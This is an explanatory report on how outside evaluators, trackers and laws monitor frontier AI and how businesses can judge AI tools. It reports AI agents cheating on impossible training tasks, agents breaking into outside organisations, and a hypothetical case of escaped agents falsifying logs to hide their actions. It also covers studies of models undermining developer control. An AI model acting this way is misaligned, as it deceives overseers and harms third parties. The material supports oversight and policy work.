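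Even six days left large gaps. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine. Earlier incidents during training and the company's plans to prevent another attack were out of scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, interview staff and reproduce the behaviour by running the models themselves. Without evidence from training, the investigators could describe the agents' cheating much better than they could explain where the tendency came from.

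The investigators also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The main facts, such as the existence of the message board, don't depend on this analysis, but figures based on sorting thousands of messages by topic probably do.

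OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the statement is still useful.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

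On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Dario Amodei had already made a similar promise for Anthropic. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can follow a model's development, instead of receiving the model shortly before its release.

The negotiations were difficult. Both companies wanted significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator with employee-level access is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

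On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing what they cover.

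Anthropic's independent evaluators work under three tiers of terms, and METR has the most generous. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Because the terms differ so much, a customer reading an evaluator's report would benefit from checking which tier applied.

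The first major test of METR's terms was its estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still publish a conclusion the company didn't welcome and tell readers that evidence was missing. This level of access can produce a credible warning, but outsiders can't check it.

OpenAI took longer and offered less. In September it published principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that his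 former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn less about a company when its employees are afraid to talk to them.

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are checking whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether models do this in tests or inside the company, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it.
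- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
- **Transluce**, a research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Its first engagement lasts six weeks, and the two sides intend a longer one in early 2027.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

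Critics immediately said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

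OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair defence of a pilot. But the process begins with telling the employer, so it would do little to help an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly.

The publication rules are better than the interview rules. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits an essential part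 of the agreement.

Apollo seems to have used that right quickly. It reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Anthropic has so far come much closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI has, at least with METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety rules, but he welcomes them as credible work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily. For customers, the most useful part of the coming reports may be the list of questions that the assessors couldn't answer.

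### Who pays, and who can end the work

METR accepts no payment from developers for its risk assessments, but it does accept free use of their models, and it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. It depends more on developers giving it access. In a footnote to its report, METR acknowledged that it wants to keep good relationships with companies and doesn't want to deter them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

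METR's record suggests that this pressure has limits. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR and five months later gave it the widest access any evaluator has.

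Commercial evaluators have more ordinary conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays for the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet. The arrangement is also in some tension with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in which Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators and expects them to hold no shares in the company.

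An evaluator that takes no money from developers needs other funding, and donors may not pay for a whole industry's inspections indefinitely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needed "a viable business model". Financial auditing offers a precedent, since companies pay their own auditors, but the law requires those audits and common standards govern them. In AI, the developer chooses the evaluator and the questions, and it can decline to renew the contract. The evaluator can respond by publishing what it has and explaining what it lacked, but it can't insist on continuing the work.

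### Trackers that use public models

Epoch AI, ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis can test a model without working inside the company that made it. They can buy access on the day the model comes out, run their tests and publish within days. This makes them faster and harder to silence than embedded evaluators, but it also means they usually learn about a model no earlier than its customers do.

Epoch AI has the broadest coverage. Besides its capabilities index and the FrontierMath benchmark, it keeps data on the computing power, cost and data centres behind frontier models, and updates them throughout the year. GPT-6 Astra led its September ranking. A firm can use the capabilities index to judge whether AI has progressed enough since the firm's last review to justify another.

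ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests how well AI systems solve puzzles unlike any they have practised. It publishes results when major models are released, most notably two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra in September. The puzzles look nothing like office work, so the scores are a poor guide to which model to buy. They are more useful as a hint of whether models are getting better at unfamiliar problems, which business software has traditionally handled poorly.

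Artificial Analysis is a company whose comparisons are the closest of the three to a buyer's guide. It combines several benchmarks into an index and measures how fast each model answers and what it costs to run. Claude Fable 5.2 led its ranking in late November. The company sells more detailed data to businesses, so its customers include both buyers and makers of models.

These trackers are not wholly independent of developers either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and in December 2024 it let ARC Prize test its o3 model months before the public could use it. Early access lets a tracker publish results on launch day, when interest is highest, and a tracker that annoyed a developer could lose that access. The tracker could still pay to use the model the day after launch, whereas METR can't buy access to an unreleased model.

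Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report, usually published in the spring, and its latest edition is from 2026. It compiles data from many sources on technical performance, investment, adoption, laws, education and public opinion, so it is useful to a board that wants an overview in one place. But just before a new edition comes out, the data in the previous one may be 15 months old. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 13-fold in that period, so a firm can't rely on the AI Index to learn what this month's models can do.

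### Evidence for governments

The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and experts nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations advise on it. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the methods for managing those risks, but makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published two short updates in autumn 2025, because a year between editions had proved too long.

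The United Nations has a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they are to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy, and the first summary was due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member state can take part in discussing the panel's work, which matters to countries that have neither a frontier developer nor a testing institute.

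Reports like these are slow because many experts have to read the evidence and agree on the wording. The delay has some value because it gives the experts time to find out whether a single benchmark result came from a fault in the test. A manager could reasonably use the reports to learn which problems persist from one generation of models to the next, and use a tracker to check the current state of capability.

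The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to describe AI in terms that people outside the field can use. Its AI Capability Indicators rate systems on nine scales, including language, problem solving, social interaction and vision. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 corresponding to the full range of human ability. The first ratings came out in June 2025 and described systems from the end of 2024. They put language at level 3, and problem solving and social interaction at level 2. A manager can compare these levels with what a job demands, which is hard to do with a score on Epoch's index. But the levels are so far apart that they show progress only occasionally, and the first ratings are older than every model in the current rankings.

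The OECD also runs an incident monitor, which continuously collects news reports of harm from AI and groups those about the same event. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, does similar work with volunteers and accepts reports from the public. Both are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but not how often, because they count the failures that reach the news and nobody counts the uses. Fifty reports about a type of software could come from a thousand uses or ten million. Reports may also rise only because journalists have become more interested.

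| Body | Subject | Access | Frequency | Use to an adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Long tasks, risks inside developers | Unreleased models, some internal systems | Several times a month | Trend in task length; how agents misbehave |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and sabotage | Unreleased models, by agreement | With some major releases | What to look for in an agent's logs |
| Epoch AI | Capability, computing power, cost | Mostly public | Continuous | When to review tools again |
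| ARC Prize | Unfamiliar puzzles | Mostly public | With major releases | Progress on new kinds of problem |
| Artificial Analysis | Capability, speed, price | Mostly public | Continuous | Shortlist of models |
| AI Index | AI as a whole | Others' data | Yearly | Background for the board |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Capabilities, risks, safeguards | Published research | About yearly, with updates | Which problems persist |
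| UN scientific panel | Opportunities, risks, impacts | Published research | Yearly | Likely concerns of governments |
| OECD indicators | Nine human abilities | Published research, expert ratings | Occasional | Rough match between AI and a job |
| OECD incident monitor | Reported harm | News reports | Continuous | List of failures to test for |

### An insurer's question

Suppose a mid-sized insurer settles 60,000 home and motor claims a year. A supplier offers it an AI agent that reads a claim, checks the policy, asks the customer for missing documents, and then pays or refuses. The insurer looked at such agents a year ago and decided against them, but now wants to know whether they have become reliable.

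The trackers can show the insurer that another look is worthwhile, because models have improved a great deal in a year on every broad measure. Artificial Analysis can also show whether the model in the supplier's product is close to the best available or two generations behind. The insurer first has to ask the supplier which model the product uses and whether that model can change without notice.

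METR's time horizons are hard to apply, though they look like a more direct answer. If an experienced claims handler needs 40 minutes for a typical claim, the insurer might expect Claude Opus 4.6 to succeed more than 80% of the time, because the model's 80% horizon was a little over an hour. But METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff in its programming comparison. If the same were true of claims, a 40-minute claim would count as a task of between 3 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours. The model's expected success rate on a 12-hour task is 50%. The real rate could also fall outside this range, because handling claims is different from software work.

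The closest public test is probably τ-bench, in which simulated customers push for things an airline's policy forbids. An insurer can write similar test claims, in which the claimant argues, flatters or threatens to complain, and see whether the agent pays.

In METR's investigation at OpenAI, the agents that began to cheat had usually received tasks that nobody could complete. An insurer gets such tasks every day, for example when a claim depends on a police report that doesn't exist. The insurer should also include some of these tasks in its trial and check whether the agent passes them to a person or invents a way to close them. The incident databases can supply more cases, such as complaints about automated refusals.

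None of these sources shows how often the agent would be wrong about the insurer's own claims, whether its mistakes would fall more heavily on some groups of customers, or how quickly dishonest claimants would learn what it accepts. The supplier's product is at least a whole system rather than a single model, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become more variable as a test widens from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

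The insurer therefore needs a trial of its own. It could have the agent decide 1,000 new claims without anyone acting on its decisions, while a handler decides the same claims without seeing the agent's answers. Suppose they disagree on 80 claims. A senior colleague reviews these without knowing which decision came from the agent, and finds that the agent was wrong in 45, the handler was wrong in 25, and both were defensible in 10.

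The agent's error rate is then 4.5% and the handlers' is 2.5%, provided the 920 decisions on which they agreed were right. The colleague should check a sample of those too, since the agent and the handler may make the same mistake. At 60,000 claims a year, a difference of two percentage points means 1,200 extra errors. The paired calculation for re-testing a model gives a 95% interval of about 200 to 2,200 extra errors, so the agent is very probably worse than the handlers, though perhaps not by much.

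The average may hide a job that the agent does well. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 claims were for less than €500, and that the agent got five of these wrong and the handlers six. The insurer could consider giving the agent only small claims, of which there would still be 24,000 a year. But if it looked at enough subgroups, it would find one in which the agent did well by luck, so it should repeat the trial on new small claims before relying on the result. It would also have to repeat the trial whenever the supplier changes the model, and it won't learn of such changes from a public tracker.

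## Laws and agreements that require developers to report

The EU and California require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to officials, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Businesses that adopt AI can read some of what developers disclose, mainly safety policies and reports on new models, but not the incident reports. The US has no federal law of this kind, and the White House relies on a voluntary agreement with six companies.

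| Rule | Who reports | What and when | What an adopter can read | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation on request; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | A summary of the training material | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A report with each new model; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Model reports and large developers' safety frameworks | Up to $1 million per violation |
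| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor's findings, to the company's own board | Nothing guaranteed | None |

### What the EU requires

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. According to a summary of the European Commission's guidance by Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, developers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. They must also tell companies that build the model into products what it can and can't do.

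That information goes to companies such as Microsoft. Under this rule, a firm that builds its own customer-service tool on a developer's model also has a right to it, but a firm whose staff only use Copilot does not and would have to ask Microsoft.

Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

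The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The deadlines come from a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The time allowed for a first report runs from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

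- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A cyberattack has an earlier deadline than a death, perhaps because an attack can spread while officials wait to hear of it.

Under the code, developers also send the AI Office a risk report on each model with systemic risk when they release the model. They have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so customers may see little of the report.

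### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has since been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines.

The first requests for information went out three weeks later, on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered model security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material.

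The AI Office requests information before it opens any formal case. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). A recall would affect every product that runs on the model, so a firm that depends on one model needs to know which of its tools would stop working. The inventory described earlier should list them.

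In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents broke into outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

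Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because the companies were still testing the models. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI") says this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. If the companies won, the Act would not cover many accidents with the newest models, since developers test and use them for months before selling them.

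Adopters can also send information to the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler. A software company that notices a model behaving worse after an update could use the reporting channel, but the AI Office is not obliged to warn the model's other customers.

### State laws in the US

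California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before releasing or substantially changing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their risk assessments. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), this report can be part of a system card.

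Developers wrote safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily for years. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. But each developer writes its own framework, so a vague promise is legally safer than a precise one. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

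The law covers some models that are not on sale. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. AISI's directors were worried about this period before a model's release. The summaries are confidential, so customers can't use them to learn what to expect from the next model.

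Incidents go to the same office. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds:

- tampering with a model that causes serious harm
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that results in injury or major property damage
- a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards

Under the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The state may share reports with legislators, the governor and the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a customer can't request a copy. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names.

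New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will be shorter than California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Customers could learn from an audit whether a developer follows its own framework, which they can't judge by reading the framework.

Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with those who check AI. As introduced, SB 813 provided for state-approved private bodies to certify models, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, provided for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help a firm decide whether to trust an audit by an unfamiliar company.

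### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not passed a law to stop them. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who heads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

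Political pressure has had more effect. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill with 15-day incident reporting "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

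In Congress, an early House draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes an objection from Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 500-fold over those three years.

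The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers transparency and incident reporting but doesn't require outside audits. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. Her party, the Democrats, will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overcoming a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a federal reporting law would probably need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

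### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
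2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to hold a first review by the end of January.

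Nobody outside the companies is responsible for checking that they keep to the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a method, so two auditors could test different things and both report success. Their reports go to the board, and none of the accord's four layers requires them to be published. A business could still ask its supplier whether the auditor found problems, and a large enough customer might get an answer. Microsoft, which supplies Copilot, did not sign the accord.

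Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). General consumer law may provide one. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promised audits but never held them might be open to such a claim. The FTC has already opened an investigation into several AI companies. The accord also leaves open the possibility of later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

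### What adopters themselves must do

Most of the AI Act's duties for adopters depend on what they use AI for. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, and pricing life and health insurance. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

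An adopter with a high-risk use will have to:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign people with the training and authority to oversee it
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell employees before using such a system at their workplace
- report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities

A firm that drafts emails with Copilot has none of these duties, but it would have them if its staff used the same tool to rank job applicants. The insurer's agent for home and motor claims is probably outside the list too, since the Act names life and health insurance. National authorities will enforce most of these rules. The AI Office directly supervises an AI product only if the same company made both the product and its underlying model, or if the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

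These duties resemble the internal oversight that many firms already claim to have. They cover the system a firm is using and don't require anyone to track what newer models can do. However, a firm that monitors its system properly should notice if an update changes how the system treats applicants.

The AI Act has also contained a duty on AI literacy since February 2025, which originally required suppliers and adopters to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission itself to encourage such training. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so older guides may be out of date and firms should check the current wording of Article 4. Firms have good reason to train their staff in any case, because executives did badly on EY's test of AI controls.

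### When a customer would learn of an incident

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a developer discovers that agents in one of its tests have escaped and copied files from a hosting company in Germany. Nobody is hurt, but the agents falsified their logs to hide what they did. The developer is large by California's standard and has signed the EU's code.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Deadline for the first report to the AI Office, since this is a cyberattack |
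| 16 February | Deadline for a report to California, if the incident qualifies |
| 6 March | The AI Office should have had an update, because the code requires one at least every four weeks |
| 15 March | The developer resolves the incident |
| 14 May | Deadline for the final report to the AI Office, 60 days later |
| Early 2028 | California's yearly summary includes the incident, without the developer's name |

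The developer might conclude that it doesn't have to report the incident to California. Nobody was injured, and copied files may not count as major property damage. The falsified logs could still qualify, because SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes the first judgment on that.

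None of these steps informs the developer's customers. If the files contained personal data, EU data protection law requires the hosting company to tell its customers without undue delay, so they would probably hear within days. A bank that uses the same model internally might learn of the attack from a newspaper, or months later from a system card.

The Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026, but the Commission did not publicly confirm its inquiry to OpenAI until mid-October. Customers knew about the attack much sooner only because the companies and outside investigators had published accounts of it. A firm that doesn't want to depend on such accounts can ask for a contract clause requiring its supplier to tell it about any serious incident involving a model the firm uses. A small customer is unlikely to get this clause from Microsoft, but a bank or a government department might.

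### The case for compulsory reporting, and the objections

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published *The Closing Window* in August 2026. The paper is mainly about how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development. Barnett also argues for reporting, because officials need to hear about a dangerous model before its developer finishes training it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, most of which are in a few large data centres that officials could monitor. But the finished model can run on a handful of chips, its files are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

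Current laws mostly don't give officials advance warning. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and California's model reports arrive at release. The AI Act does require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But frontier models now routinely exceed that amount, so officials learn little from the notice about what a particular model can do. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks governments to watch progress in automating AI research especially closely. He also suggests interviewing staff and having permanent inspectors like those at US nuclear plants.

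Readers who think catastrophe is unlikely may not find this convincing. A simpler argument for required reporting is that a developer has an obvious reason to keep quiet about its own accidents, and other developers could avoid the same mistakes if they knew about them. They may not find out under the current rules, because the reports are confidential.

Industry's main objection is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and legislators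 introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 alone. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which writing a page of facts about an incident is a trivial expense. Yearly audits and staff to assess risks before each release will cost more.

Developers also worry that reports could expose trade secrets or show attackers a weakness before anyone has fixed it. These risks justify delaying publication, but not keeping a report secret permanently. Software companies often disclose a security flaw once a fix is available, and regulators could publish AI incidents in a similar way. California's anonymous summaries will protect developers, but customers need to know which model was involved in an incident.

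Conflicts between state laws are a more serious problem for some other AI rules than for reporting. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, told a panel in December that some states require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may keep to do so. A company may be unable to meet both requirements. It can usually satisfy every state's incident-reporting rules by meeting the shortest deadline and using the broadest definition of an incident, although it still has to file several forms about the same event.

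Butler, who spoke on the same panel, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, so that one federal standard would satisfy everyone. Trahan's revision would instead set a minimum and let states exceed it. Someone would then have to decide which state laws exceed the minimum, which could be hard if, for example, a state law had a shorter deadline than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident.

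## Is adoption outpacing monitoring?

The share of US businesses using AI grew by about two fifths between November 2025 and October 2026, from 17.3% to 24.6% in the Census Bureau's survey. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it grew about sixfold over the same period. These growth rates don't show that capability is outpacing adoption, because a share of firms can't exceed 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit. At its recent growth rate, the Census figure would reach 100% in about three and a half years. McKinsey's figure was already 88% in 2025, so it can grow by at most another 14%.

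Comparing the growth rates of AI adoption and oversight can mislead, even when both are measured as shares of firms. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 firms use AI and 60 of those keep an inventory of their tools. A year later, 250 use AI and 100 of those keep an inventory. Oversight seems to be catching up, since inventories have grown by 67% and adoption by 39%, and the share of adopters with an inventory has risen from 33% to 40%. But the number of adopters without one has also risen, from 120 to 150, so a regulator who has to deal with the resulting accidents might not call this progress, even though an auditor probably would.

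### Adoption and internal oversight

Showing that adoption is outpacing oversight requires asking similar firms the same question at least twice. IBM's finding that 77% of large organisations see adoption outpacing governance is based on executives' impressions at one point in time. An executive might give that answer because controls are getting worse, or because the company recently started looking for unapproved tools and found many.

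Between AvePoint's earlier and later surveys, the share of organisations that couldn't tell whether staff used unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6%. The later survey had 750 respondents, so a rise of 11 points is too large to be due to chance unless the earlier sample was very small. The rise could still reflect a different mix of companies or more honest answers, and it covers only one part of oversight. It is therefore modest evidence that the gap between adoption and monitoring is widening at larger organisations, and it isn't evidence about very small businesses.

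EY has surveyed executives several times, but its published figures can't simply be read as a trend because the surveys covered different groups. The December survey covered only leaders at organisations that use agents. If they reported better controls than leaders in the September survey, the reason could be that organisations with agents needed controls more.

A public statistics office could answer this question fairly cheaply. The Census Bureau's longer AI questionnaire drew about 117,000 replies last winter, perhaps 20,000 of them from firms that use AI. A survey needs about 1,560 adopters each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share with an inventory. One added question, repeated every year, would be enough for the country as a whole and probably for several firm-size classes.

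### How far capability moves between reviews

The gap between what AI can do and what a firm knows about it is easier to estimate. Suppose that a firm reviews the state of AI every *T* months and that the time horizon doubles every *d* months. By the time of the next review, the horizon has grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

The best estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is about four months. The older estimate of seven months serves here as a slower case:

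| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |

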